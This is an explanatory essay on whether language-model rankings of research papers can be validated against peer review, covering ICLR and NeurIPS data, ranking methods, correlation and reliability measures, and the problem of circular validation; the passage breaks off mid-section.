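# Validating language-model rankings of research papers independently of peer review

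## How does a language model rank papers, and what would it mean to validate the ranking?

In peer review, other researchers in a paper's field comment on it, usually score it, and advise the editor or committee that decides whether a journal or conference will publish it. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates their first credible reviews of whole papers to around 2023. Researchers have since used these models to produce model rankings, which order papers from best to worst based on scores or comparisons between papers. Some developers offer these rankings to help reviewers, and others offer them to replace reviewers.

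Anyone who relies on a model's ranking needs some reason to think that the papers at the top are better than those at the bottom. Developers usually look for it in peer review, by ranking already reviewed papers with the model and measuring how closely its order matches the reviewers'. The value of this check depends on where the human scores come from, how the model produces its ranking, and what the developers claim about that ranking.

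### How ICLR reviews a paper

Many of the studies use one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue for machine-learning research. In its retrospective on the 2026 edition, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. The committee accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions but about 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision, because authors withdrew about 5,000 before then.

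Each paper typically gets three to five reviewers. ICLR's reviewer guide asks them, among other things, whether the paper supports its claims and contributes new knowledge of value to the community. Reviewers mark soundness, presentation and contribution separately, state how confident they are, and give an overall rating. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rating could only be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 in 2024 and 2025; for 2026 the scale changed to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Authors then reply, reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the result. Senior area chairs calibrate decisions across area chairs and take the hardest cases to the programme chairs. In the current round, ICLR released reviews on 29 October 2026, allowed public discussion until 11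 November, and scheduled decisions for 9 December.

Peer review gives a paper first scores, revised scores and a decision, and these can disagree, so there is no single "human score". Kargaran and colleagues found that 23% of the 2025 reviews had their scores raised after the authors' replies and about 1% had them lowered. These changes moved nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% out of it. Scores for the same paper also moved closer together, by 9 to 10% on average, perhaps because reviewers had read the replies or each other's reviews. The 2026 scores all date from before the authors' replies. The organisers reset them after someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, and published the names of authors and reviewers during the discussion period. They also gave the papers to new area chairs. A correlation with the 2026 scores therefore compares a model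 with reviewers' first impressions, while the final 2025 scores reflect their opinions after discussion.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) treats conference decisions as imperfect proxies for scientific quality because they depend on factors such as discussion, capacity limits and the conference's own criteria.

Researchers often use ICLR because it leaves rejected papers on OpenReview together with their reviews. This lets a study check the bottom of a ranking as well as the top, which isn't possible with a venue that publishes only the papers it accepts. However, public reviews can end up in a model's training data, and a model trained on the verdict for a paper is no longer predicting it, a problem researchers call contamination. Results from ICLR are also primarily about machine-learning papers.

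### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

The simplest way to rank papers with a language model is to have it score each paper separately, then sort the papers by score. A paragraph of instructions is enough for the scoring.

A model's scores tend to cluster. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from 1 to 10 based on their titles and abstracts. They chose papers whose human scores covered the full scale. The model rated 97% of them between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for its highest score, so nobody could have used these ratings to pick out the best twenty.

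The alternative is to show the model two papers, ask which is better, and repeat this for many pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, built such a system, also on GPT-4o-mini, and compared it with direct ratings from the same model, most of which clustered around 6 and 7. They start from the idea that judges are generally more reliable at choosing between two things than at grading either alone. What remains is to turn a heap of separate verdicts into one order. Counting each paper's wins is a start, but a paper may owe its wins to weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, corrects for this. Under the model every paper i has a strength b_i, and the chance that it beats paper j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

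P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Two papers of equal strength each win half the time. A paper whose strength is 1 higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose strength is 2 higher has an 88% chance.

Suppose the language model compares paper A with paper B ten times and prefers A seven times, then compares B with paper C ten times and prefers B seven times. (Repeated answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random.) The fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths that make these results most probable. A 70% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the strengths are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C. The zero is arbitrary, since only differences matter. The formula gives A an 84% chance of being preferred to C, even though the language model never compared them.

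If we add ten comparisons of A with C and A wins eight, no set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly. The closest fit is 0.76, 0 and −0.76, which gives A a 68% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C. If C had instead beaten A seven times out of ten, the model would have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each paper would have won ten of its twenty comparisons, and all three strengths would have been equal. Huang and Zhou cite work showing that language models' preferences are sometimes inconsistent in this way.

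The formula estimates results for pairs that were never compared, so a sample of pairs is enough. Zhang and colleagues ranked a pool of 7,158 ICLR 2024 papers, which has about 25.6 million possible pairs, and report a good ranking from comparing fewer than 2% of them.

Two other methods for combining verdicts come from games. Elo, the chess rating system, adjusts both papers' ratings after every comparison, so the order of comparisons affects the final ratings. In the version Huang and Zhou ran, a paper gains 16 points for beating an equally rated paper and almost 32 for beating a much higher-rated one. TrueSkill estimates each paper's strength and how uncertain that estimate is.

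### Rank correlation, reliability and validity

A reference measure is what researchers check a model ranking against. Psychologists call it a criterion, and papers on language models often call it the "ground truth", even though it is usually a list of reviewer scores. *Kurate Paper Rankings* (Oderbolz and Hafner, 2026), a validation study of the automated ranking service Kurate, builds its preferred ground truth by sorting papers into talks, posters and rejections, and then by average reviewer score within each group.

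Rank correlation is the usual measure of agreement between two orders. It runs from −1 for reversed orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for identical ones. The most common version, Spearman's rho, is the ordinary correlation between the papers' positions in the two lists. If two rankings of five papers differ only in the order of the top two, rho is 0.9. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of papers instead. In the same example, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Low values of tau are easier to interpret than low values of rho. Huang and Zhou's Elo ranking had a rho of 0.41 with the human scores and a tau of 0.285. That tau means roughly 64 pairs in 100 were in the same order as in the reviewers' scores, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

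A rank correlation does not measure how close the model's scores are to the reviewers' scores. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions under several sets of instructions. At first, it rated papers 1.46 points higher than the reviewers did on average. Telling it to be as selective as an area chair cut the gap to 0.20 points but barely changed the rank correlation, which rose from 0.377 to 0.387.

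Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same papers agree. For ICLR's 2025 reviewers, Huang and Zhou put it at 0.327 for a single score. This means that roughly a third of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between papers, and the rest from who happened to review them and from chance. Averaging the four or so reviews that a paper receives raises the reliability to 0.663. GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings were also inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.417 across three runs over the whole conference. Noise in the reviewers' scores also limits how well any ranking can correlate with them. Huang and Zhou estimate that a ranking that matched the reviewers' shared opinion perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.82 with the recorded scores for the full conference.

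Validity is how far a measurement tracks what people say it tracks. A program that ranked papers by title length would be reliable, because it would give the same order every time, but it would not be a valid measure of research quality. Qin and colleagues take their account of validity from the educational psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who treat it as a property of a particular interpretation of a score rather than of the score itself. On their view, nobody can judge whether a ranking is valid until someone has said what it is supposed to mean. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation is not by itself evidence for acting on it.

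### Four claims that a validation might support

The most modest claim about a model's ranking is that it predicts reviewers' scores. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, trained a model to do this by rewarding it whenever it picked, out of two ICLR papers, the one with the higher average review score. On ICLR 2025 papers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' scores. Reviewer scores are the right reference measure for this claim, so testing it requires no deeper theory of quality. The test papers must be ones whose reviews the model has not seen, and it helps to know how well one human reviewer's scores predict the others'.

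A ranking might also predict how often later papers will cite a given one. Zhang and colleagues make a claim of this sort for their pairwise system. A fair test has to wait for citations to accumulate and compare papers of similar age and field. The papers should also be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may recognise the ones that became famous. Success would show that the ranking predicts attention, which good papers often get but some bad papers also get.

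The claim that a ranking measures quality is a stronger one, and quality may not be a single thing. In a post on their policies for 2027, the ICLR organisers write that reviewers judge a paper on both correctness and significance. They describe correctness as mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as "entirely subjective", reflecting a research community's collective taste. Any single score has to combine the two. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested a reviewing system called AIPR on ICLR papers. AIPR's overall score gives novelty twice the weight of rigour, but another developer could reasonably do the opposite. Testing whether a ranking measures correctness would require papers whose errors are known independently of the ranking. Evidence about significance is harder to find, since the organisers say that the true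 impact of research often shows only after years.

A model that predicts reviewers' judgments well doesn't necessarily measure quality well. If reviewers favour polished prose, a model with the same bias will predict their judgments well but measure quality badly. A model that catches errors the reviewers missed will disagree with them because it has judged those papers more accurately.

The remaining claim is that decisions made with the ranking are better than decisions made without it. Even a good ordering does not guarantee this. In Huang and Zhou's sample of 232 papers, direct scoring and Elo had almost the same rank correlation with the reviewers, 0.422 and 0.410. But when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper with a score below 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had also scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Most of this difference came from the cut-off.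 When they adjusted each method's cut-off on the full set of 11,513 submissions to reject the right share of papers, direct scoring did slightly better. These results all measure agreement with reviewers. To find out whether decisions improve, a conference would have to give the ranking to some committees but not others, preferably at random, and compare the papers they chose and the mistakes they made. Even an accurate ranking could fail to improve decisions if the committees already knew the information it provided.

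How much of this evidence a system needs depends on its intended use. Georgantas proposes AIPR for triage, flagging weak submissions for a second look, and expressly does not claim that it ranks strong papers or replaces a reviewer. For triage, the bottom of the ranking matters, especially how many good papers end up there. Other systems are meant to complement human reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Such a system is useful when it adds something the human reviews lack, so close agreement with them counts only partly in its favour.

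King and Worthington report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, but they tested written reviews, not rankings. Zhang and colleagues present their system as a redesign of peer review, in which acceptance follows from a paper's place in the model ranking. Replacing peer review in this way would require evidence about both quality and decisions. It would also replace only part of what review does, because the ICLR organisers count improving papers among its purposes, and a rank gives authors no guidance on what to revise. Oderbolz and Hafner describe Kurate as a "low-cost alternative to traditional peer review", but they validate it against ICLR's reviewer scores and committee decisions.

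## Why is it circular to check a replacement for peer review against peer review?

The usual argument for replacing peer review is that it is unreliable or biased, and there is evidence of both. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has run experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. According to Georgantas's summary of the results, roughly half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review, although reviewers are better at rejecting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about who wrote a paper affected reviewers' recommendations.

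Suppose a developer starts from this evidence, builds a model ranking to replace peer review, and then validates it by showing that it agrees with reviewers' scores. The developer is assuming that the scores are too poor to decide which papers to accept but good enough to show that the ranking works. If the ranking agreed with the reviewers perfectly, it would repeat all their mistakes and improve only the cost. If it agrees only partly, some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes and others may be reviewers' mistakes that the model avoided, and the developer cannot use the reviewers' scores to tell them apart.

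Circular validation means checking a replacement for peer review against peer review itself, or against something peer review has shaped. The Kurate study is an example.

### Two machines with the same agreement

A small calculation makes the problem exact. Suppose that every paper has a quality, Q, and a certain appeal to shared taste, T. Shared taste means preferences that reviewers and language models have in common but that are not quality, such as a liking for polished prose, fashionable topics or well-known institutions. Put everything in standardised units, so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that Q and T are unrelated. H is the reviewers' average score for a paper, and A and B are the scores from two machines:

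H = 0.6 Q + 0.6 T + noise

A = 0.8 Q + noise

B = 0.8 T + noise

Each score has its own noise, just large enough to give it a standard deviation of 1. To find the correlation between two scores, multiply their weights on each property they share and add up the results. A and H share only quality, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. B and H share only taste, and they also correlate at 0.48. (These are ordinary correlations; rank correlations would be slightly lower.)

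| Source of the scores | Correlation with reviewers (H) | Correlation with quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Machine B | 0.48 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| A second panel of similar reviewers | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| An exact copy of H | 1 | 0.60 |

Machine A is the best judge of quality in the table, yet it ties for the lowest agreement with reviewers. A developer could increase that agreement by mixing B into A, but this would make the ranking worse. Checking whether A agrees with reviewers as well as they agree with each other would also lead the developer to conclude that A falls short.

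Suppose a good paper on an unfashionable topic is one unit above average in quality and one unit below average in taste. On average, reviewers give such a paper 0, A gives it 0.8 and B gives it −0.8. Both machines miss the reviewers' score by the same amount, A because its score reflects the paper's quality and B because its score reflects only the topic. Recruiting more reviewers would not help tell the machines apart, because both would correlate with the reviewers at 0.57 even if the reviewers' noise averaged out completely.

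The result depends on shared taste. If reviewers were only noisy, with H = 0.6 Q + noise, A would still correlate with them at 0.48, but B would at 0. A second panel would correlate with the first at only 0.36, so we would correctly conclude that A judges quality better than a panel does. The check is therefore circular because of biases that the model might share with reviewers, not because of noise alone.

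Someone might still reason that if a ranking tracks reviewers, and reviewers track quality, the ranking must track quality at least a little. Correlations do not chain together like this. If a ranking correlates with reviewers at a, and reviewers correlate with quality at b, the ranking's correlation with quality can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.48 and b = 0.6, that range runs from −0.41 to 0.99. To guarantee that the ranking correlates positively with quality, a would have to exceed 0.8, which is close to the ceiling of about 0.82 that Huang and Zhou estimated for ICLR. In Georgantas's test, AIPR running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.60 on 100 papers from ICLR 2026. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that evidence about an old mental test carries over to a new one only if the two correlate so highly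 that neither reliably measures anything the other does not.

### What makes a measure independent

An independent measure is a reference measure that the review process did not produce and that does not share errors with the model ranking. "Errors" here means everything in a measure other than quality, including taste and noise.

An independent measure can be useful even if it tracks quality less well than reviewers' scores do. Suppose researchers find such a measure, K = 0.5 Q + noise. A correlates with K at 0.40, the reviewers' scores at 0.30 and B at 0. These correlations show that B doesn't track quality and that A judges it better than the reviewers, which no amount of reviewer data could show. A weak measure requires a larger sample, and researchers would need roughly 350 papers before the gap between 0.40 and 0.30 was twice its standard error.

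Independence fails most obviously when developers train or instruct the model to give the reviewers' answer. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on review scores, so its agreement with such scores shows that the training worked. Instructions can have a similar effect. In one condition, Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the score patterns of past reviews and told it to choose a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. These instructions brought its average rating to within 0.05 points of the reviewers', but its rank correlation with them fell to 0.321.

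Language models can come to share human tastes without anyone intending it, because they learn from human writing and may pick up the preferences in it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote papers after reading their AI-written reviews. The changes were cosmetic, but the papers' scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. Clearer writing could justify some of that increase, but a score for soundness should not have changed.

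Peer review can also contain language models' errors. Baumann and colleagues, using labels from AI-detection software, count 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. In their data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A model may therefore agree with an AI-written review for reasons that have little to do with the paper.

A model that saw review decisions during training becomes a partial copy of H. To avoid this, Georgantas used a model whose training data ended in August 2025 to score papers whose decisions came out in January 2026. These dates rule out memorised decisions, but the model may still share the reviewers' tastes.

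Finally, the review decision may cause the outcome that researchers use as a check. For instance, acceptance may bring a paper more readers and therefore more citations. If a later outcome depends only on the reviewers' score and correlates with it at 0.5, machines A and B would both correlate with the outcome at 0.24. Such an outcome can't distinguish A from B any better than H could, even though it looks independent because it arrives years later and doesn't come from the committee.

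### When agreement is enough

Agreement with reviewers is the right standard for some purposes. Cronbach and Meehl describe the case where one test substitutes for another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. The new test need only give much the same results for less work. A conference that was happy with its reviewers' judgment but short of reviewers could justify a model ranking the same way, although the correlations would have to be far higher than 0.48.

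Georgantas proposes using AIPR for triage, which is less demanding than replacing peer review. He tested it on 300 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them rejected. The conference had rejected 90% of the fifth that AIPR scored lowest using GPT-5.4-mini. He also ran AIPR with the larger GPT-5.4 on 100 of these papers, and the conference had rejected all 15 in the lowest band. Georgantas founded AIPR and stands to gain from good results, but he fixed his hypotheses before comparing any score with a decision. He also concedes that "no analysis exceeds its ground truth". Checking AIPR against conference decisions is not circular here, because the claim is about which papers reviewers would reject.

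Even so, machines A and B would do equally well on such a test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the fifth of papers that either machine ranks lowest get reviewers' scores averaging 0.67 below the mean. But the papers A picks are 1.12 units below average in quality, while those B picks are of average quality but out of fashion. B does little harm beyond wasting time if a person then reads each flagged paper with an open mind, but the committee loses good papers if it treats the flag as a reason to reject. Agreement with reviewers is therefore enough for a tool that predicts their decisions, but it is enough for triage only when someone else still judges the quality.

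### How thermometers came to correct the sense of touch

A more ambitious reply is that new instruments often start from an old standard and end up correcting it. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the classic case in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged heat by touch. They trusted early thermoscopes, which showed differences in heat without numbers, because these mostly agreed with touch. But if you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope shows a single temperature, and people rightly believe it. Lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, quote Chang's conclusion that "the later standard can contradict the earlier one", provided that the two agree well enough overall.

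Cronbach and Meehl had used the same example half a century earlier. They give four reasons why people came to trust the thermometer, and only the first is agreement with the old standard, touch. Its readings were related to how hot things felt, and different observers agreed on them. The thermometer also revealed regularities that were unclear by touch, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands as it warms.

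Their other example is closer to peer review, because the old standard was human judgment. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions of their pupils, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgment. Cronbach and Meehl present this change as legitimate too, but here they don't list the further evidence that justified it.

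If the same lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, touch must be unreliable. Opposite decisions by two committees on the same paper likewise show that peer review is unreliable. But if both hands had been in hot water beforehand, the lukewarm water would have felt cool to both, and nothing in the sensation would have revealed the mistake. In the same way, comparing reviewers with each other can reveal the noise in their judgments but not the tastes they share.

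Later scientists had to choose between thermometers that disagreed, without knowing the true temperature. The nineteenth-century French physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air thermometers, but it didn't prove that they showed the true temperature.

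Model rankings can pass a test like Regnault's. When Georgantas had AIPR score the same papers repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the same model given a one-paragraph prompt. But machine B would also pass if its noise were small enough.

Stronger evidence came from instruments that worked on different principles. As Granados Mateo recounts, the physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which converts heat into an electric signal) and alcohol thermometers. All of them gave about −40°C. It would be a strange coincidence if such different devices were wrong by the same amount.

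### Networks of partial checks

Psychologists have turned this kind of reasoning into a method called construct validation. Cronbach and Meehl argue that when no criterion fully captures a quality, researchers should test a whole network of predictions about it. Their example is a test that measures "compulsive rigidity" by whether patients count the dots in a figure. The obvious check is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better a sign than counting dots. If the test and the psychiatrist agree, researchers can conclude that the two have something in common, but they still have to find out what it is. The same is true when a model agrees with a panel of reviewers.

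Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring something and validity as agreement between very different ways, which makes independence a matter of degree. They also ask researchers to measure several traits by several methods, because otherwise a high correlation may come from the method. In one of their examples, from 1934, students' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected the students' general impressions of each other.

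A model that scores papers on several dimensions could have the same fault. AIPR's scores for its four usable dimensions correlate with each other at 0.49 on average. Georgantas considers this consistent with the model partly fitting the scores to an overall verdict. Campbell and Fiske's method would compare AIPR's rigour scores with separate evidence of rigour, such as errors that other researchers have found. If the rigour scores matched AIPR's novelty scores better than the known errors, they would not be measuring rigour in particular.

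With three suitable measures, researchers can even estimate how well a ranking tracks quality without ever observing quality. Take machine A, the reviewers H and the weak measure K from the earlier example. Any two of them share only quality, so A's correlation with quality is

√(r(A,H) × r(A,K) / r(H,K)) = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8

where r stands for the correlation between two measures. This is the right answer. But suppose we replace A with B and K with a measure of taste, 0.5 T + noise. All three correlations stay the same, and the formula gives B a score of 0.8 too. A network of checks that all share the same taste will therefore validate that taste. What matters is how differently the checks can go wrong, and adding more checks of the same kind does not help.

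Such networks take a lot of work, and even psychologists seldom build them. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What if papers have no true quality?

All of this assumes that papers have a quality that reviewers and models can judge correctly or incorrectly. Early scientists of heat faced a similar doubt about temperature. The NYU notes describe operationalism, the view that each type of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature. The equivalent view for papers is that quality is whatever a conference's reviewers score highly.

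On that view, checking a ranking against reviewers is sound, but much of the reason for replacing them disappears. Reviewers whose scores define quality can be slow, expensive or inconsistent, but they can't all be biased in the same direction, because there is no separate standard of quality for their scores to depart from. A developer can't use this defence and also claim that the ranking corrects the reviewers' biases.

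A weaker version of the doubt is more convincing. Regnault's test assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time. Correctness is similar, because a proof either contains a given error or does not. Importance may be different, since a paper can matter a great deal to one group of researchers and hardly at all to another. Baumann and colleagues similarly regard disagreement among reviewers as a valuable feature of peer review, because different experts notice different things. If ICLR's organisers are right about significance, some of the taste that the calculation above treats as error in H is part of what the conference is trying to measure.

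The circularity argument is therefore strongest for claims about correctness. Anyone who claims that a ranking measures importance has to specify whose sense of importance they mean, or define importance by some consequence, such as other researchers building on the work. Otherwise, nobody can say what would count as an independent measure.

### Circular checks and worthless checks

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asked how much is wrong with arguments of this kind. Suppose someone tests whether the senses are reliable by collecting a large sample of beliefs based on them, checking each one by looking, and finding that 97% are true. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but the tester can establish the premises only by trusting the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity and argues that it does not make the argument useless. If the senses are in fact reliable,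 and people may trust them without first proving it, the argument can give someone who already relies on them a good reason to think they are reliable.

A circular argument for the reliability of the senses can't persuade anyone who truly doubts them, because that person would reject the evidence too. It also can't distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later remark that crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test if we used the crystal ball to check its own predictions. The article also describes the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's case of a driver who tests her fuel gauge by reading it, concluding that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and counting each reading as a success.

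Testing a model on reviewers' scores is close to circular, as with the fuel gauge, if the model was also trained on reviewers' scores. The test is more informative for a model that had no such training, because its ranking could have turned out to be unrelated to the scores. If reviewers know anything about quality, a complete lack of agreement would be a bad sign, as it would have been for the Binet scale. Checking such a model against peer review is therefore a real test, though an easy one, since machine B passes it.

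The value of the result depends on what the developer has already said about peer review. According to the encyclopedia article, once someone has a reason to doubt a source, more evidence from that source cannot remove the doubt. A developer who complains only that reviewers are noisy can still use their scores, because averaging many scores reduces the noise. But a developer who complains that reviewers favour polished papers from famous institutions has given a reason to distrust those scores as a test, and needs a reference measure that polish and fame do not affect.

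## How much does agreement with human reviewers show?

Some model rankings published in 2026 correlate with ICLR reviewers' scores at 0.6 or more, and a single human reviewer often does worse. What these correlations show depends on how noisy the reviewers' scores are and why the model agrees with them.

### Kurate against the reviewers

Kurate ranks preprints by their predicted scientific impact. To test it, Oderbolz and Hafner, of the consultancy Swiss Economics, drew a random fifth of the ICLR 2026 submissions on each topic, 3,854 papers in all. Kurate used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models' training data ended before ICLR published the 2026 reviews, so they could not have memorised the verdicts.

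The models scored each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and compared it with 30 others. Oderbolz and Hafner turned the scores into one ranking and the comparisons into two more, one by share of wins and one by TrueSkill. They checked all three against the reviewers' average scores and against the ground truth they preferred, which combines decisions with scores. As a human benchmark, they picked one reviewer per paper at random and compared that reviewer's score with a ranking built from the remaining reviewers.

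| Ranking | Correlation with average reviewer score | Correlation with decision, then average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kurate, direct scores | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Kurate, TrueSkill | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Kurate, share of wins | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The results hardly changed when the models compared papers only with others on the same topic. Direct scores did better than pairwise comparisons throughout, which goes against the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' system. More comparisons would probably not have helped the pairwise rankings catch up, because they improved little after the first 10 to 15 per paper. Huang and Zhou also found that direct scoring did better with GPT-4o-mini on their 232 papers. It reached 0.48 and Elo reached 0.41 when they averaged five direct scores per paper so that both methods used the same number of model calls.

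Oderbolz and Hafner conclude that Kurate distinguishes good papers from bad ones more accurately than one would expect of a qualified human reviewer. They add that if the reviewers' consensus is noisy or biased, Kurate's true performance "may be even higher". They also acknowledge that conference acceptance is not the same as the long-term impact Kurate is meant to predict.

They support these conclusions with what they call an out-of-sample check on ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers about language models and optimisation. Acceptance rates again fell from the top of Kurate's ranking to the bottom. But those papers and their reviews predate the models' training cut-offs, which were August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models may therefore have seen the verdicts, which makes the main 2026 test stronger evidence.

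### Telling rejected papers from accepted ones

Georgantas tested AIPR on the easier task of separating papers that ICLR 2026 accepted from papers it rejected. His sample of 300 had 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 accepted as talks. He measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AIPR reached 0.82 with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.87 with the larger GPT-5.4 on 100 of the papers. When the papers were divided into fifths by score, the conference had rejected 90% of the lowest fifth, and 77%, 45%, 35% and 18% of the fifths above it, in ascending order of score.

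These numbers would be somewhat different at a conference, because half of the papers in Georgantas's sample were accepted, whereas ICLR accepted only about 27% of all submissions. He estimates that at ICLR's rate about 96% of the lowest-ranked fifth would be rejections, but flagging papers at random would already be right 73% of the time. Talks also made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample, and they are the easiest to tell from rejections.

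He then gave GPT-5.4 a single paragraph of instructions in place of AIPR's rubric of about 2,200 words and its second pass with a literature search. GPT-5.4 had to score each paper from 0 to 100, with higher scores for papers "more likely to deserve acceptance". It reached 0.80 on the same 100 papers. The difference of 0.07 from AIPR's result could easily be chance (p = 0.09), since 100 papers are only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.10 or more. Most of the agreement therefore comes from what GPT-5.4 learned in training. It may have learned what good research looks like or what ICLR tends to accept, and comparing its scores with ICLR's decisions cannot show which.

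Other models and instructions do much worse. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that one model's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.60 and another's at about zero. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on ICLR 2026 decisions. Their ratings were no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51, but when the models placed papers in percentiles, the AUROCs rose to 0.66 and 0.72. A developer who changes the model or its instructions therefore has to repeat the validation.

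Georgantas claims only that AIPR can flag weak papers, and his reading of the errors supports that limit. Weak papers tended to get high scores when reviewers had rejected a competent manuscript for contributing too little, or when finding the flaw would have required rerunning an experiment or reworking a proof. Models also have trouble distinguishing among the strongest papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between talks and posters.

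### Two committees reviewing the same papers

The two NeurIPS experiments directly measured how unreliable review decisions are. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of their 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee therefore accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had picked papers at random, the overlap would have been about a quarter.

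NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed. Accounts of both experiments give a figure of 50.6%, but Feilian Huang points out in *The Review Lottery* (2026) that this was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted in 2014, and the share that it did not accept in 2021. Huang also notes that authors withdrew 118 of the 2021 papers from both committees. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining 764.

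Decisions are this fragile partly because so many papers score near the cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as if the conference accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed a rating by one level.

The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Because the two committees scored the same papers separately, these correlations are direct estimates of the reliability of a committee's average score.

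ICLR has no second committee, so researchers estimate reliability from how far the reviewers of each paper agree. If a single score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

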